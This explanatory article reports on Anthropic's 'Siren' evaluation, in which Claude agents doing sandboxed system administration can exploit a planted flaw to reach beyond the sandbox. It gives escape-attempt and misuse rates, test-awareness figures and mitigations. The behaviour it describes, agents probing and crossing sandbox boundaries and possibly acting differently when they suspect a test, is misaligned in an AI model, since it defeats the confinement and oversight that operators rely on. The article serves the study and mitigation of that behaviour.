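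Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models cross a barrier when they can, using a test called Siren. In more than 1,700 scenarios, Claude does routine system administration in a sandbox with a deliberate flaw. Something that would help with the task lies outside that sandbox, and a second sandbox surrounds the whole scenario. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that recent models looked or tried to reach outside in 21–32% of scenarios but used what they found in a clearly unacceptable way in only 0.6–1.6%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) puts the rate of clearly unacceptable use at 25.8% and 12.7% for two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, respectively.

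The improvement is large, but Anthropic can't fully explain it. Training that discourages crossing boundaries probably explains some of it, but not all of the newest Mythos model's result. Anthropic also detected suspicion of a test in 67% of Sonnet 5.5's scenarios and can't tell whether this made the models more restrained. If suspicion caused all of the restraint and would be absent in real use, a measured rate of 1% would correspond to a real rate of about 3%. But Anthropic also chose flaws that were easy to find, wrote prompts to tempt the models and turned off its products' usual safeguards, all of which could make the measured rate too high. The company says its figures do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

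Siren also tested some remedies. Describing the sandbox and its rules in the instructions cut the share of scenarios in which recent models looked or reached outside it to about 2% or less, according to Anthropic's announcement. Infobae reports a reduction of 68–96%, which would leave some models above 2%. Giving the models a way to report flaws in the sandbox also lowered the rate, by 7 to 33 percentage points. Both remedies depend on the model knowing that it is confined and understanding how people want it to behave there. Developers could not use them on an agent that wasn't supposed to know it was in a sandbox, and an agent trained without human language would first have to learn to understand the rules.
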